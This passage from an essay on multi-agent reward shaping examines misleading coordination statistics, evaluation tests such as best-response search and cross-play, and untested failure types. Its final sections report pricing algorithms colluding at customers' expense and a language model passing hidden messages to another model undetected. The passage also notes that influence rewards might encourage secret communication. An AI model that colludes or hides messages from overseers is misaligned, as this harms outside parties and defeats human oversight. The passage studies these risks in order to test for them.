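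The simple model can assign the wrong credit when the value of an action depends on a partner's action. If both hunters choose at random, hunting stag brings the team 5.5 on average and hunting hare 4.5, so the model gives each agent 1 more credit for stag than for hare. The second hunter would get this extra credit even if the first had chosen hare, in which case choosing stag lowers the team reward from 6 to 3. Deshmukh and colleagues show that adding terms for pairs of actions can fix this in a small game, but the model then has more quantities to estimate.

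### Statistics that look like coordination

The April version of Urgun and Gungor's paper used three statistics to describe the effects of its rewards. Payoff imbalance measures how unequal the agents' rewards are. The correlation of their shaping signals measures whether the agents tend to earn bonuses at the same time. The mutual information between their actions measures how much one agent's choice reveals about the other's. These statistics did not affect which reward won. A designer can easily compute all three from a log, but each can be misleading as evidence of good teamwork.

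Payoff imbalance comes closest to measuring the fault in Forced Coordination, where giving all the placement credit to one cook stopped the pair from learning. But two cooks who never deliver anything have an imbalance of zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection has an imbalance of zero and a total payoff of 2, while the outcome where only one player defects has an imbalance of 5 and a total of 5. Payoff imbalance alone can't be used to decide which outcome is worse, because that depends on whether the designer cares about the total or about each agent's owner.

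The April version treated a correlation near zero as a possible sign of a breakdown in coordination. But it also described Asymmetric Advantages as a layout that calls for complementary roles, and such roles can produce a correlation near zero. Suppose one cook earns a bonus for fetching an onion once every 20 steps, and the other earns an equal bonus for serving a soup once every 20 steps, always at a different step. The correlation is about −0.05, although the pair may be coordinating perfectly. A high correlation isn't reliable evidence of good coordination either. The manual reward in the later version splits every bonus equally between the cooks, so their shaping signals are identical and the correlation is 1 whatever they do. Pairs trained on it still delivered more than one invalid soup per episode.

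Mutual information has a different weakness, which Boutilier's game illustrates. The table shows four ways the agents could behave in s2, where matching actions earn 10 and mismatched actions lose 10.

| Behaviour in s2 | Mutual information | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both always play a | 0 bits | 10 |
| They match, playing a half the time and b half the time | 1 bit | 10 |
| They never match, with each action equally common | 1 bit | −10 |
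| Each chooses independently at random | 0 bits | 0 |

The statistic is the same for perfect success and complete failure. It is also zero for a pair that has settled on a fixed convention, since an action that never varies carries no information. It can be high even when neither agent responds to the other. Hammond and colleagues note that two decisions may be correlated because of a common cause. For example, two cooks who both turn towards the pot when the soup is ready would appear coordinated even if each ignored the other.

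The statistics are more useful for spotting changes than for grading a reward. If the correlation suddenly falls after a revision in the same kitchen, someone should watch the agents and find out why. The November version replaced these statistics with task-specific measurements, such as whether a reward favours picking up an invalid soup.

### What each test can detect

The following tests all have clearer meanings than those statistics, but each leaves something out.

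| Test | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed single actions | A bonus for a useless or harmful act | Partners' responses and later consequences |
| Reallocated credit | An agent that needs its own bonus to learn | Whether the equilibrium changed or only the learning |
| Best-response search | An agent that could gain by changing alone | A better outcome that requires several agents to change |
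| Cross-play | Dependence on the training partner | Whether conventions, unfamiliar situations or weak partners are to blame |
| Added bystanders | Harm to someone outside the reward | Harm to anyone missing from the test |
| Task return | Any fault that lowers the task reward in the tested conditions | The cause, and harm that the task reward does not count |

Replaying actions takes the least compute of these tests because it requires no training. Urgun and Gungor used it to find the bonus for picking up an invalid soup. But they kept the partner still during the replay, which made it almost a single-agent test, so it could not have shown that the supplier would stop passing onions. Replaying also covers only the states in the recording, and a new reward may lead agents into states that the recorded agents never reached.

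Reallocating credit takes two sets of training runs, one for each division of the reward. It gave the clearest result in the cooking experiments because nothing else changed, but it would show nothing about agents that learn from a single team reward.

In a best-response search, the designer fixes every agent except one and trains that agent to maximize its reward. Running the search with the training reward shows whether the joint policy is stable while the bonuses last, and running it with the task reward shows whether an agent would abandon its part once they are gone. The search would have exposed the problem in Escape Room, where the lever-puller gets no reward for pulling. It would find nothing wrong with ten drivers on the bridge, because no driver can save time by switching alone. Finding no improvement is also weak evidence that none exists if the task is hard to learn. A supplier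 that fails to learn the value of passing onions during training may also fail to learn it during the search.

Cross-play needs two controls that Powell and colleagues' final evaluation lacked. One pairs the agent with unfamiliar partners trained with the same bonus, and the other measures each partner's score with its own teammate.

Their results do show why methods should be scored on task reward. On Random0_Medium, the ensemble whose bonuses came from a language model earned the most shaped reward (task reward plus bonuses) of all the methods, 146.1, but the least task reward of the four new ensembles, 47.1. A designer who ranked the four by shaped reward would have picked the one that did worst on the task.

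Whether a test reveals harm to bystanders depends on whether its designers include them and where they place them. A test in an empty room with wide corridors would have revealed little about the assistant that moved boxes into other people's way, so bottlenecks are a sensible place to start.

Task return should remain the final check, measured over repeated runs and with a range of partners. Even then, it can mislead us about why a team succeeded, as the reward log did when the promised reward was never delivered.

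### Failures that remain untested

Hammond and colleagues divide multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and whether cooperation is wanted. A failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents have the same goal and conflict if their goals partly differ. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as competing firms keeping prices high at their customers' expense.

Most of the evidence in the seven cases is about miscoordination. The six-state game, the two cooks and the separately trained partners all have agents that share a task reward, and five of the six tests in the table above were designed for such teams or suit them.

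Only some of the cases count as conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define as any outcome in a mixed-motive game that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, and so does an assistant blocking a bystander when it could have helped its user equally well by stepping aside. But the outcome in which an altruist earns 0 and its selfish partner earns 5 does not, because any improvement for the altruist would leave the partner worse off. A designer who looked only for conflict would therefore miss this kind of exploitation. Comparing each agent's return with what it would earn as an independent learner, as Chelărescu did, can detect some of it.

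The experiments on altruism, inequity penalties and payments also trained their agents together. They did not test how agents trained separately with different versions of these rewards behave together, although agents with different owners would often meet this way. Such tests, called cross-play, are routine in cooperative cooking games. They would be more informative here because an unfamiliar agent might exploit another agent as well as misunderstand it.

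None of the seven cases included a test for collusion. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are shops that cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by cutting them. An altruism weight above 2/3 makes high prices stable, as does DRIVE's exchange of rewards. The shops' combined return rises from 2 to 6, a best-response search finds no profitable deviation, and shops trained separately with the same bonus work together without difficulty. These checks miss the harm to customers, who are not part of the game.

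Pricing software may collude even without such a bonus. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, in which profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors after stations adopted adaptive pricing algorithms. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem. The players' payoffs cannot be used to distinguish the two, because they are the same in both cases. Adding customers to the test as bystanders and measuring what they pay would at least show the harm.

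Rewards for influence raise a related concern when agents communicate in ordinary language. In another study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without detection in 26% of attempts, and less capable models succeeded less often. A hidden message earns the same influence reward as an open one if it has the same effect on what the recipient does. The influence-reward experiments in earlier sections had no overseer to hide messages from, so they provide no evidence about whether such a reward would encourage secret communication.

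Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are also better at pursuing goals that differ from the designer's.
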